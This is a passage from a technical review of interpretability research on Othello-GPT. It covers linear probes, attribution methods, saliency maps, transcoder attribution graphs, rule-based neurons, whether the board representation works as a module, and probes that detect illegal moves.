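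Probe accuracy supports this explanation. A probe for empty and filled squares was 76.8% accurate before the first layer's attention heads and 98.9% accurate immediately after them. Before the heads run, the residual stream contains only the latest move and its place in the sequence, so the 76.8% probably comes mostly from how full the board is at that point in the game. No MLP runs between the two measurements, so the heads must account for the whole improvement.

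The weights show what a head writes when it attends to a move, but not how strongly it attends. Nanda had noted that if a head spread its attention evenly over all earlier moves, its signal for each one would weaken as the game went on. He and his co-authors therefore measured what the heads wrote in actual games. They took 4,569 partial games that included a move to A4, made versions with that move replaced by a different one, and compared each head's output along the "empty" direction for A4.

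Nanda and colleagues separated the cases where the player to move had filled A4 from those where the opponent had. Two of the eight heads attend only to the player's own moves and three only to the opponent's, so different heads supply the "played" signal in the two cases. They converted each head's output into a probability before comparing the heads, which is a weakness because these probabilities don't add up to the probe's overall probability. The raw scores would have given a cleaner division.

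### Reading a neuron from its weights

Probe directions can also help explain what a neuron responds to, because we can compare the neuron's input weights with each board direction. Nanda compared them for L5N1393 (neuron 1393 in layer 5), the neuron that had led him to relative labels, and interpreted it as a detector for the legal-move pattern described earlier, in which C0 is empty, D1 is yours and E2 is mine.

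The probe directions explained 64% of the neuron's input weights. If this is a share of their squared length, random weights would give about 25%, because the board directions span at most 128 of the 512 dimensions. The match is therefore much better than chance, but over a third of the weights is unexplained. In a sample of 50 games, the positions where the neuron was most active always had the discs on D1 and E2 that this interpretation requires.

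The neuron's output weights strongly raised the logit for C0, as expected, but they also slightly raised the logit for D1, which can't be a legal move because the pattern requires a disc there. Later layers might cancel this increase, which direct logit attribution would miss because it measures only what a neuron adds to the output directly.

A second, more serious problem appeared when Nanda compared the neuron's activations with and without the pattern. Almost all the high activations had the pattern, but so did many negative ones, so the pattern seems to be necessary for the neuron to fire strongly, but not sufficient. He thought the neuron might detect a narrower version of the pattern and left the question open. The unexplained part of the input weights might contain the missing condition.

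### When exact shares mislead

Attribution can divide a result exactly among features and still credit the wrong one. Nanda at first found several layer 4 neurons whose output weights aligned with "empty" directions, so each neuron seemed to compute whether one square was empty. This made little sense, because the network can get that information from its first attention layer.

This happened because his "empty" directions overlapped with the output vectors for moves. A legal move always goes to an empty square, so a probe trained late in the network can use a high score for a move to predict that its square is empty. The neurons' output weights matched the output vectors even better, with cosine similarities of about 0.8 to 0.9. The neurons were probably raising the logits of moves, and part of their output also raised the probe's score for "empty".

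The same thing can happen with any directions that aren't orthogonal. If two directions of length 1 have a cosine similarity of 0.6, a part that writes 1 unit along the first also gets a share of 0.6 in the second. Counting both as separate contributions credits the part twice. But the overlap may be useful to the network. As Nanda pointed out, the network may use the fact that a square is empty to raise the score for moving there. We can't distinguish this from accidental interference using the shares alone.

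Normalisation causes a different problem, because heads and MLPs read the residual stream after a step that rescales it by its overall size, and every part affects that size. In the invented example, the stream (2, 2) has length 2.83, so dividing by the length turns the reading of 2 into 0.71 and the MLP's share of −2 into −0.71. This suggests that the reading would be 1.41 without the MLP. But removing the MLP's vector leaves (3, 2), which has length 3.61, so the reading becomes 4/3.61, or 1.11. The shares are exact if the scaling factor is held at its value for that input, but they don't predict the reading after a part is removed.

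For a feature that lies on a circle, such as the day of the week, we can still split each of the two coordinates exactly into the heads' contributions, but we can't split the angle this way. If one head writes (1, 0) and another writes (0, 1), their vectors lie at 0° and 90°, but their sum lies at 45°.

### Saliency maps of the board

Li and colleagues had already found a way to do attribution with their two-layer probes. Their latent saliency maps show how much a predicted move depends on each square of the board the network represents. To explain a move, they:

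1. record the probability $p_0$ that the network gives the move;
2. for each square $s$, edit the activations to change that square's state and record the new probability $p_s$;
3. score the square as $S_s = p_0 - p_s$.

Li and colleagues then subtracted the board's average score from each square's score and coloured the squares by the result. For the network trained on random games, the high scores were on exactly the squares that made the move legal. For the network trained on championship games, many other squares also had high scores. They thought this made sense, because experts choose moves using features of the whole board.

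That explanation is plausible, but the probes could also be partly responsible. They were much less accurate on the championship network, and edits made with a less accurate probe may change more than the intended square.

The maps also take a lot of computation. Each square needs its own edited run, with several steps of gradient descent at each edited layer, whereas a linear reading takes one run and one multiplication per part. Linear directions would make each edit faster, but a full map would still need a separate run for every square. Li and colleagues describe their method as a generalisation of TCAV, an earlier method that measures how the output changes for a very small step along a concept's direction. One backward pass through the network would calculate this for every square, but the effect of such a small step may be a poor guide to whether flipping a disc would make a move illegal.

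The map can also miss discs that a move flips. Suppose a move to A1 flips B1 and C1 because D1 holds one of my discs. If we change C1 to mine, the move is still legal because it flips B1. If we change B1 to mine, the move can't flip anything in that row. The map therefore highlights B1 but not C1. If the move also flips discs along another line, it stays legal when we break either line alone, so the map can miss both lines.

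A saliency map shows how a square affects the final prediction through all the later layers, which dividing a single probe reading among components can't do. But it doesn't identify the components responsible. For example, it might show that a move depends on B1, but not which heads computed who owns B1 or which neurons used that information.

### Tracing features back through several layers

An additive split goes back only one step. If a head copied a disc's owner from an earlier position, the split credits the head, even if an MLP computed the owner at that position. To go further back, we have to explain how the outputs of the head and the MLP depend on their inputs, and that involves their non-linear steps.

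He, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability*, did this without patching activations, in a six-layer Othello network that they trained themselves. They trained sparse autoencoders on the output of every attention layer and MLP, which gave them an approximate list of the features that each part added to the residual stream. They then made the network linear for one input at a time:

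- They held each head's attention pattern fixed, so that its output was a weighted sum of features from the positions it attended to.
- They replaced normalisation with a linear approximation.
- They wrote each neuron's activation function as $z\,\sigma(z)$, where $z$ is the neuron's input, and held the gate $\sigma(z)$ fixed.

For a ReLU, the gate is 1 when the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. In the invented example the gate is 1, so this method gives shares of 1, 3 and −2. Other divisions are possible, and the method gets this one by ignoring how the parts affect the gate.

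In one game, He and colleagues traced a feature that represented part of the board after White played the eighth move. One head copied the "mine" label of a disc from White's previous move, where the label had the same meaning. Another head read three discs stored as "mine" on Black's move and contributed to a feature in which they were "yours". This suggests that the network keeps relative labels up to date, although their meaning changes every turn, by using separate heads for the two players' moves, and that the heads that read the opponent's moves can reverse the labels.

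In another case, an MLP feature combined three moves that formed a white–black–white line to detect that White had just flipped a disc. This fits Nanda's suggestion that MLPs work out the flips and attention heads combine them with earlier information. But these are individual cases, and He and colleagues don't claim to explain the whole network. In the first case, the three largest contributors accounted for only a small part of the feature's strength, although most of the others had similar meanings. Even in this small network, about 1,000 features were active at each position.

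To check the method for MLPs, they compared it with patching for 180 features. For each feature, they listed the five most important earlier features according to each method. The average overlap, measured as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in at least one, was 0.68. Two lists that share four of their five features would score 0.67, so the methods mostly agreed.

The method can also fail completely. Suppose a neuron helps compute "$a$ or $b$" as

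$$1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - a - b).$$

When $a$ and $b$ are both 1, the ReLU is off and the output is 1. Holding the gate at zero gives all the credit to the constant. Patching $a$ or $b$ alone doesn't reveal its contribution either, because the other keeps the output at 1. Saliency maps have the same problem with a move that is legal along two lines.

### Attribution graphs in language models

Researchers at Anthropic applied similar ideas to language models, but replaced the MLPs instead of holding their gates fixed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, trained a cross-layer transcoder, a network whose sparse features read the residual stream at one layer and help to reproduce the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones. For each prompt, they:

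- replaced the MLPs with the transcoder's features;
- froze the attention patterns and the scaling factors of the normalisation steps;
- added an error term to each layer, equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version.

The only non-linear steps left are the features' own activation functions. Before that step, the input to a feature $t$ is a sum over its sources:

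$$h_t = \sum_s a_s\,w_{s\to t}.$$

Here $a_s$ is the strength of source $s$, and $w_{s\to t}$ combines all the linear paths from $s$ to $t$. The sources are earlier features, token embeddings and error terms. Researchers can draw each contribution as an arrow to make an attribution graph, then follow it from the output back to the prompt.

In one example, an 18-layer model was given the invented name "National Digital Analytics Group" and the letter N, and had to complete the acronym. The graph had a path from each of the last three words, through features for its first letter, to a feature for saying "DAG". "National" had little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspected that it mainly affected where the heads attended, which the graph leaves out.

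The full graphs are too large to read, since the graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows. Ameisen and colleagues typically removed about nine tenths of the nodes, which lost 20% of the behaviour explained. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) kept the features that accounted for 80% of all features' effect on the final logit, and the arrows that accounted for 95% of all arrows' effect.

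Without error terms, and with attention running normally, the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model led to the same top prediction as the original on only 50% of test prompts. With them, the outputs match exactly, but *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds for only one prompt at a time, because each prompt has different error terms. An exact match also doesn't prove that the transcoder uses the same mechanisms as the original MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by changing features in the original model, and found that the effects mostly agreed with the attribution graphs.

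Error terms have no incoming arrows, so a path that reaches one can't be traced back any further. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes two measures of how much this affects a graph. The completeness score is the average share of a node's incoming influence that doesn't come from error terms, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels along paths without error terms. Across 100 prompts, three types of transcoder had completeness scores of 0.89 to 0.90 but replacement scores of 0.58 to 0.62.

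We would expect this gap if small errors build up along a path. If 90% of the influence at each step avoids error terms, only 59% still avoids them after five steps. *CLT-Forge* (2026) reports better scores for GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement, but about a fifth of the influence still passes through error terms.

Completeness can also hide a failure to explain the behaviour a researcher cares about. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edited a single fact in a model's weights but kept the transcoder from before the edit. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only about 0.06. Neither score changed much on prompts about other facts. The error terms contained the new knowledge that the old transcoder couldn't represent.

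Researchers can avoid these errors by using the model's own neurons as nodes. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a replacement score of 1 when all the neurons are included. But these graphs are much larger, and a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. When only 10 to 100 active units were kept, the paper found that one family of transcoders had higher replacement scores than the neurons, while another did not.

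Attribution graphs built with frozen attention patterns also leave out why the model attends to a particular word. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a prompt that mentions Aunt Sally and later stops after the word "Aunt". The original graph had a strong arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it didn't explain why the model attended to the earlier "Sally".

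Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of what it reads at two positions. If $q_i$ are the feature contributions at the position that attends and $k_j$ are those at the position it attends to, the score is

$$\Bigl(\sum_i q_i\Bigr)^{\!\mathsf T} W \Bigl(\sum_j k_j\Bigr) = \sum_{i,j} q_i^{\mathsf T} W k_j.$$

An attention score divides exactly into contributions from pairs of query and key features, but not into separate contributions from single features. If we hold the query or the key fixed, the score becomes linear in the other. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) uses this to measure how much of a score each known feature explains and how much remains unexplained.

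For the Aunt Sally prompt, Kamath and colleagues found that features for the names of aunts and uncles helped draw attention to "Sally". When they suppressed those features in the relevant heads, the model predicted generic names for an aunt instead. However, the split applies to one attention score at a time, while the softmax makes the attention to each position depend on the scores of all the others, so a full explanation of why the model attended to "Sally" would also have to cover why it attended less to the other words.

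Kamath and colleagues also gave up some linearity when they added attention to the graphs. To identify which heads carried each contribution, they used sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer, so contributions through the MLPs were no longer linear and might apply only to the prompt being studied. They had tried two methods that avoided this, but errors built up across the layers until error terms dominated the graphs.

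## Whether the board works as a module

Tracing a result back to the input gets harder as the paths get longer, because errors build up. A stopping point in the middle of the network would help. Nanda suggested that the board representation could be this point in Othello-GPT, since we know what its directions mean.

Nanda called a circuit end-to-end if it runs from the input tokens to the output logits, and modular if it starts or ends at an interpretable feature inside the network. Almost all earlier work on transformer circuits studied end-to-end ones, because inputs and outputs are easier to interpret than the activations in between. In Othello-GPT, some modular circuits would compute the board from the list of moves, and others would compute the legal moves from the board. Nanda compared this to recovering the source code of a compiled program. Someone who has found the program's variables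 can study one function at a time instead of the whole program at once.

Modular circuits should be shorter than end-to-end ones, and researchers can reuse them. Someone studying a neuron that reads the owner of D4 doesn't have to work out again how the network computes that owner. But we need to know exactly which directions connect the circuits that compute the board to the circuits that use it. Nanda pointed out that a probe might work well with a cosine similarity of only 0.7 to the true direction. Only about half of that probe's squared length would lie along the true direction, so it could mislead researchers about both sets of circuits.

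We can study the two halves separately only if the board is a real interface between them, which means that:

- the board contains everything the later parts need to predict legal moves;
- the later parts use it;
- the earlier parts finish it before the later parts read it;
- no information about legal moves bypasses it.

In principle, marking each square as mine, yours or empty is enough to determine the legal moves, even without knowing which colour is to move. The network's representation of the board is slightly less reliable than its accuracy per square suggests. If a probe gets 99.6% of squares right and its errors are independent, it gets the whole board right only 77% of the time, although many of the errors won't affect which moves are legal. Later parts of the network clearly use this representation, since editing it changes the predicted moves as expected. It is less certain whether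 the network finishes computing the board before using it, or whether other information bypasses it.

### How the network builds the board in parallel

An Othello disc belongs to whichever player last placed or flipped it. If Othello-GPT recorded at each position in the move list which discs that move flipped, it could compute the owner of D4 at a later position from the last move that placed or flipped the disc there. The model does record flips, and Nanda and colleagues could read and edit them along linear directions.

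However, the discs flipped on move 20 depend on the board after move 19, which depends on the discs flipped on move 19, and so on back to the start. A transformer can't work through this chain one move at a time, because an attention head can read only what previous layers computed at earlier positions.

A reader's comment under *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, a 2024 post by Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, points out that if the network finishes the board at the same layer for every position, it can't use the finished boards from earlier moves to build the current one. By the time they are available, the current one is finished too. This rules out a separate component that works out all the flips, since it would need its own earlier outputs as inputs. The network would have to build each board from earlier ones that are only partly worked out.

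Lin and colleagues think OthelloGPT computes the board state with many simple rules, each of which covers a small part of the board and is usually right. Their worked example, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule. If the latest move is A4, and B4 and C4 are filled, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as "yours". These squares run in a straight line from A4, so the move may well have flipped the discs on them, and any disc it flipped is "yours" from the next player's point of view.

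The rule works as follows, with the network's layers numbered from 0 to 7:

1. Neuron 260 in layer 0 fires when the latest move is A4.
2. This helps to activate neuron 421 in layer 1, which pushes B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours".
3. If B4 is still empty, neuron 377 in layer 0 fires and keeps neuron 421 off. Three attention heads in layer 0 suppress neuron 377 if B4 appears earlier in the move list.

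In a sample of 50 games, neuron 421 stayed off in the six games where B4 or C4 was still empty when a player moved to A4. It fired in the other 44, but in seven of those, B4 or C4 was "mine", so the neuron pushed the probe's reading of at least one square the wrong way. The reading of those squares was correct by layer 4 in all seven games. Lin and colleagues often saw readings rise and fall between layers like this, as we would expect if the network adds up many rules that have exceptions.

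This is only one rule, and its effect was measured in only one position, where it accounted for 20% to 25% of the shift towards "yours" between layers 0 and 1. Lin and colleagues say they can't rule out that the network also learned a single compact algorithm. The comment under their post raises the opposite possibility, that a much simpler method wouldn't fit into a transformer of this size. Even a general rule for flips would have to run separately for every square and direction.

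Local rules may also leave out part of the process. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) described flips with rules about how many "mine" discs must flip in a given direction before the line reaches a "yours" disc. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Maar identified circuits that carry changes of ownership across the whole board from one move to later ones. That paper doesn't classify these circuits as rule-based, so its method would miss them.

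However the network computes the board, the result responds correctly to flips. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) took 1,000 positions in which the next move flipped exactly one disc, and compared that move with another legal move that didn't flip it. After layer 5, the probe's score for "mine" against "yours" on that disc differed by an average of 14 logits between the two moves, which changes the odds by a factor of about a million.

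### How the later layers use the board

Lin and colleagues count 1,036 patterns that make a move legal, or 15 to 18 for each playable square. Each pattern is an empty square, a run of one to six opposing discs next to it, and one of the player's own discs at the far end. A corner has 18 because the run can have six possible lengths along each of three lines.

Lin and colleagues tested whether single neurons detect these patterns by treating each neuron as "on" when its activation was above a threshold. On 60,000 boards, they found 610 neurons that each detected a group of patterns for one move with an F1 score above 0.99. In layers 4 to 6, such neurons covered 75.2% of all patterns. Lowering the F1 cut-off to 0.9 and including neurons that respond to patterns for several moves raised coverage to 90.6%.

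"Heuristic" seems the wrong word for this half of the computation, because a complete list of the patterns specifies exactly which moves are legal, and layers 4 to 6 have 6,144 neurons to store it. The word fits the rules for building the board better, since those rules can be wrong.

When Lin and colleagues switched off individual pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6, the probability of the corresponding move fell by an average of only 1.5 percentage points. In layer 7, switching off a pattern neuron raised the probability by an average of 15 points, so these neurons normally make legal moves less probable. They suspect that this comes from training on random games, where every legal move should get the same probability. Otherwise, a move that is legal along three lines might be boosted by three sets of neurons and become too probable.

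*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* looked for such rules automatically, by fitting a decision tree to every MLP neuron. A decision tree predicts a number from the answers to a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 is yours. Each prediction could use at most four questions, which could be about the state of any square, the latest move or the discs that move had flipped. The researchers fitted the trees on 6,000 games, then converted the branches that led to high activations into readable rules.

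In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. This figure depends on the 70% cut-off and the size of the trees. A pattern with a run of three discs has five conditions (the empty square, the run and the disc at the far end), so a tree with four questions can't check it completely. Some of the other 55% may therefore follow rules that are too long for these trees.

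The trees worked about equally well when the researchers gave them the board that the probes read from the network instead of the true board. This supports the modular approach, because we can predict many layer 5 neurons from the board directions without tracing how earlier layers computed the board.

The researchers also replaced the well-explained neurons with their trees, one layer after another, and the network's legal-move accuracy stayed high. When they instead removed the same neurons or fixed them at their average values, accuracy fell sharply, especially for layers 5 and 6. They left out layer 7 because simple rules didn't explain it well.

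The researchers ran a more precise test of whether the neurons do what their rules describe. For each playable square, they chose two three-square patterns that make a move there legal and switched off the neurons whose rules matched one of them. They then compared games where the move was legal through that pattern with control games where it was legal through the other. The table also gives the results without the 12 playable squares nearest the centre, where the neurons' functions seemed to overlap more.

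| Effect on the legal move | Target pattern, all 60 squares | Control, all 60 squares | Target pattern, 48 outer squares | Control, 48 outer squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in logit | 1.61 | 0.72 | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 0.057 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.031 |
| Probability fell below 10% of its original value | 28.7% | 9.4% | 34.4% | 7.9% |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value | 5.8% | 1.5% | 7.7% | 0.8% |

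The paper describes the effect as about 5 to 10 times as strong for the target pattern. This ratio roughly matches the counts of very large drops in probability on the outer squares, but the average drop was only about twice that in the control games. On most boards, the move kept more than a tenth of its original probability with the target neurons switched off. The researchers conclude that other mechanisms, which they have not found, predict the same moves.

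### Legal moves that appear before the full board

If the network finished computing the board before using it, the correct board should appear in an earlier layer than the correct moves. For every position, Nanda and colleagues found the first layer at which their linear probes read all 64 squares correctly. They also applied the network's output matrix to each layer to find the first one at which the most probable moves were exactly the legal ones.

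From about move 30, the correct moves sometimes appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. In a growing share of positions, the probes did not read the whole board correctly at any layer.

The comparison itself could explain part of this. The board counts as finished only when the probe gets all 64 squares right, while a position late in the game may have only a few legal moves to identify. A probe that got 99% of squares right, with independent errors, would fail this test on nearly half of all boards. Nanda and colleagues therefore tried two looser tests, one requiring 90% of the squares and the other only the squares needed to show that each legal move is legal. The moves still came first in some late positions, so the strict test can't be the whole explanation.

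The network may use simpler rules late in the game, when an empty square is more likely to be a legal move. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it might combine whether a square is empty with other simple features, such as whether the square is on the edge or surrounded by one player's discs. Lin and colleagues found another possible shortcut in neurons that respond more to the move number than to the moves themselves. Edges and corners are rarely legal early in a game, so the move number alone helps predict which moves are legal. These neurons seem to get this number from the vectors that mark each move's place in the sequence, which would bypass the network's representation of the board.

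Even so, the network still uses the board. When Nanda and colleagues edited its board representation in 1,000 positions after move 30, its predictions averaged 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit. Flipping a disc doesn't change which squares are empty or how many moves the players have made, so a shortcut based only on those facts would keep predicting the original moves. The low error rate suggests that the board can override such shortcuts in the final prediction. Nanda and colleagues suggest that either several circuits predict moves in parallel, or early layers make a rough prediction that later layers refine using the board.

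The layers that compute the board also overlap with the layers that use it in ordinary positions. Nanda sometimes had to edit the board before layer 4, and the network sometimes hadn't finished computing it before layer 5. Lin and colleagues found that the network mostly computes the board by about layer 5 and the legal moves in the last two layers, but even very early layers contain some information about legal moves.

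A modular analysis could still work if the layers that compute the board state overlap somewhat with those that use it. Nanda asked whether the network might switch from computing a square's state to using it at a different layer for each square. If so, a researcher could draw the boundary square by square instead of between two layers. But if neurons regularly use a square's state before later layers correct it, no such boundary exists, and we would have to treat the board state as a series of provisional estimates.

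### Squares and colours inside the board

A linear probe treats "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" as unrelated directions, although both say the same thing about different squares. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* tests whether the directions have a common structure. Its probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square, a vector $f_c$ for each of the labels mine, yours and empty (which the paper calls colours), and a linear map $M$ that turns the activation $x$ into a matrix $B$. The score for label $c$ on square $s$ is

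$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\mathsf T} B f_c, \qquad B = M(x).$$

The ideal $B$ is a sum of products $r_s f_c^{\mathsf T}$, one for each square and its current label. For example, let D4 and E4 have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and let "mine" and "yours" also have the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1). If D4 is mine and E4 is yours,

$$B = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix},$$

and if we exchange the owners,

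$$B = \begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

Adding the four vectors together would give (2, 2) in both cases and lose track of who owns which square.

This probe used 52 numbers per square and two per label, and reached 99% accuracy with 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for separate linear probes. One of the two label dimensions separated empty from filled squares, and the other separated "mine" from "yours". Edits made through the probe left almost no errors, even when they changed several squares at once. But the researchers tried many combinations of edit sizes for each test case, which may make the edits look more reliable than they would be with fixed sizes.

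The probe is still linear in the activation, so it doesn't contradict the earlier results. With 64 numbers per square, it can reproduce any set of separate linear probes, so we learn nothing new from it. With 52, it has to fit the board into 104 dimensions instead of 128, so the squares must share some of them.

To check whether ordinary compression could explain the smaller number of parameters, the researchers kept only the most important dimensions of the separate linear probes. With the same number of parameters as the new probe, the compressed probes got 85% of squares right, and they needed about 50% more parameters to reach 99%. But the researchers compressed these probes after training, whereas the new probe could adapt to its limited size during training. A linear probe trained at the compressed size from the start would have been a fairer comparison.

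The square vectors give more direct evidence of structure. For each square with *n* neighbours on the board, the researchers listed the *n* squares with the most similar vectors. About 60% of the listed squares were true neighbours. Distances in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in similarity between pairs of squares. When the researchers trained the same kind of probe on artificial activations, with a random vector for every combination of square and label, distance explained only 24%. The artificial activations represented the same boards, so the difference probably comes from how Othello-GPT arranges its directions.

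If the later layers read the board in this form, a modular analysis could describe one interface for squares and another for labels. The paper doesn't claim that they do, or examine how this structure relates to the network's computation. The pattern neurons don't obviously use it, since each responds to particular squares rather than to a shape anywhere on the board.

### The same board from different moves

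Different games can lead to the same position, and pairs of such games are a good test of whether a network predicts moves only from the board. For example, if Black plays C4, White C3 and Black D3, the board is the same as after Black D3, White C3 and Black C4. A network that used only the board would have to make the same predictions after both sequences. If the predictions differ, some other information about the moves must have reached the output.

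Cao and colleagues report that Vafa and colleagues (2024) ran tests of this kind. The Othello-GPT trained on championship games sometimes predicted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that led to the same board. It also produced mostly invalid games when the researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones. The network trained on synthetic games didn't fail in this way.

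Cao and colleagues conclude that a network can predict legal moves almost perfectly, and the board can be read from its activations almost perfectly, while the network probably relies on memorised statistics about move sequences. The championship network isn't a good example, because Li and colleagues found that neither its moves nor its board was close to perfect. Its failures could mean that it never learned an accurate board. But the general criticism is sound, because reading a board from an activation doesn't test whether the network treats identical boards the same way.

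Before Vafa and colleagues published their results, Nanda had predicted that if a language model learned a world model, the world model would probably be one circuit among many, so it would be easy to find inputs on which the output contradicted it. On this view, inconsistent predictions show that the world model doesn't fully determine the output, but they don't show that it doesn't exist. This is still a serious problem for modular analysis, because a researcher who studied only the circuits that use the board would predict the wrong output on those inputs.

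Yuan and Søgaard compared seven language models, but they didn't test whether a model gives the same predictions when different games lead to the same board, so their comparison doesn't answer this criticism.

Cao and colleagues tested how well the synthetic network follows the rules over a whole game by having it generate 1,000 games from its own predictions. It made no illegal moves in 885 of them, and about one move in 500 was illegal overall. This is higher than the 0.01% error rate for the network's top predictions because the researchers sampled from all its predictions, including the improbable ones.

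They then looked for signs of rule-breaking in the activations after layer 5. They replaced one move in real games with an illegal one, which landed on an occupied square, outflanked nothing, or would have been legal only for the other player. A linear probe told legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. When it also had to identify which rule the move broke, its accuracy was 78%, compared with 25% for guessing among the four classes.

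The probe was worst at detecting moves to occupied squares, which is surprising because empty squares are the easiest part of the board for the network to compute. The probe may depend on flips instead. Every legal move flips at least one disc, so an activation with no new flips would suggest an illegal move. But if a player moved to A4 a second time, a rule such as the one in neuron 421 might still mark the nearby discs as flipped.

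Cao and colleagues also built a detector that doesn't need examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activation moves from one position to the next:

$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert.$$

Here $z_t$ is the activation after layer 5 at move $t$. The detector compares $d_t$ with its average at the same point in legal games and treats unusually short steps as signs of an illegal move. It then compares the four steps from the suspected move onwards with the four before it. Illegal moves might produce shorter steps because they cause fewer flips inside the network, but the researchers didn't test this explanation.

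The detector's AUROC was 0.68 for illegal moves overall (0.5 is chance), 0.76 for moves that outflanked nothing and 0.60 for moves to occupied squares. At the threshold that best balanced its two kinds of error, it flagged 37% of legal moves. Measuring the steps between sparse autoencoder features, instead of between the original activations, raised the overall AUROC to about 0.75 for the best of eight types. Cao and colleagues didn't test whether pushing an activation towards "illegal" changes the network's next prediction, so we don't know whether any later layer uses this information.
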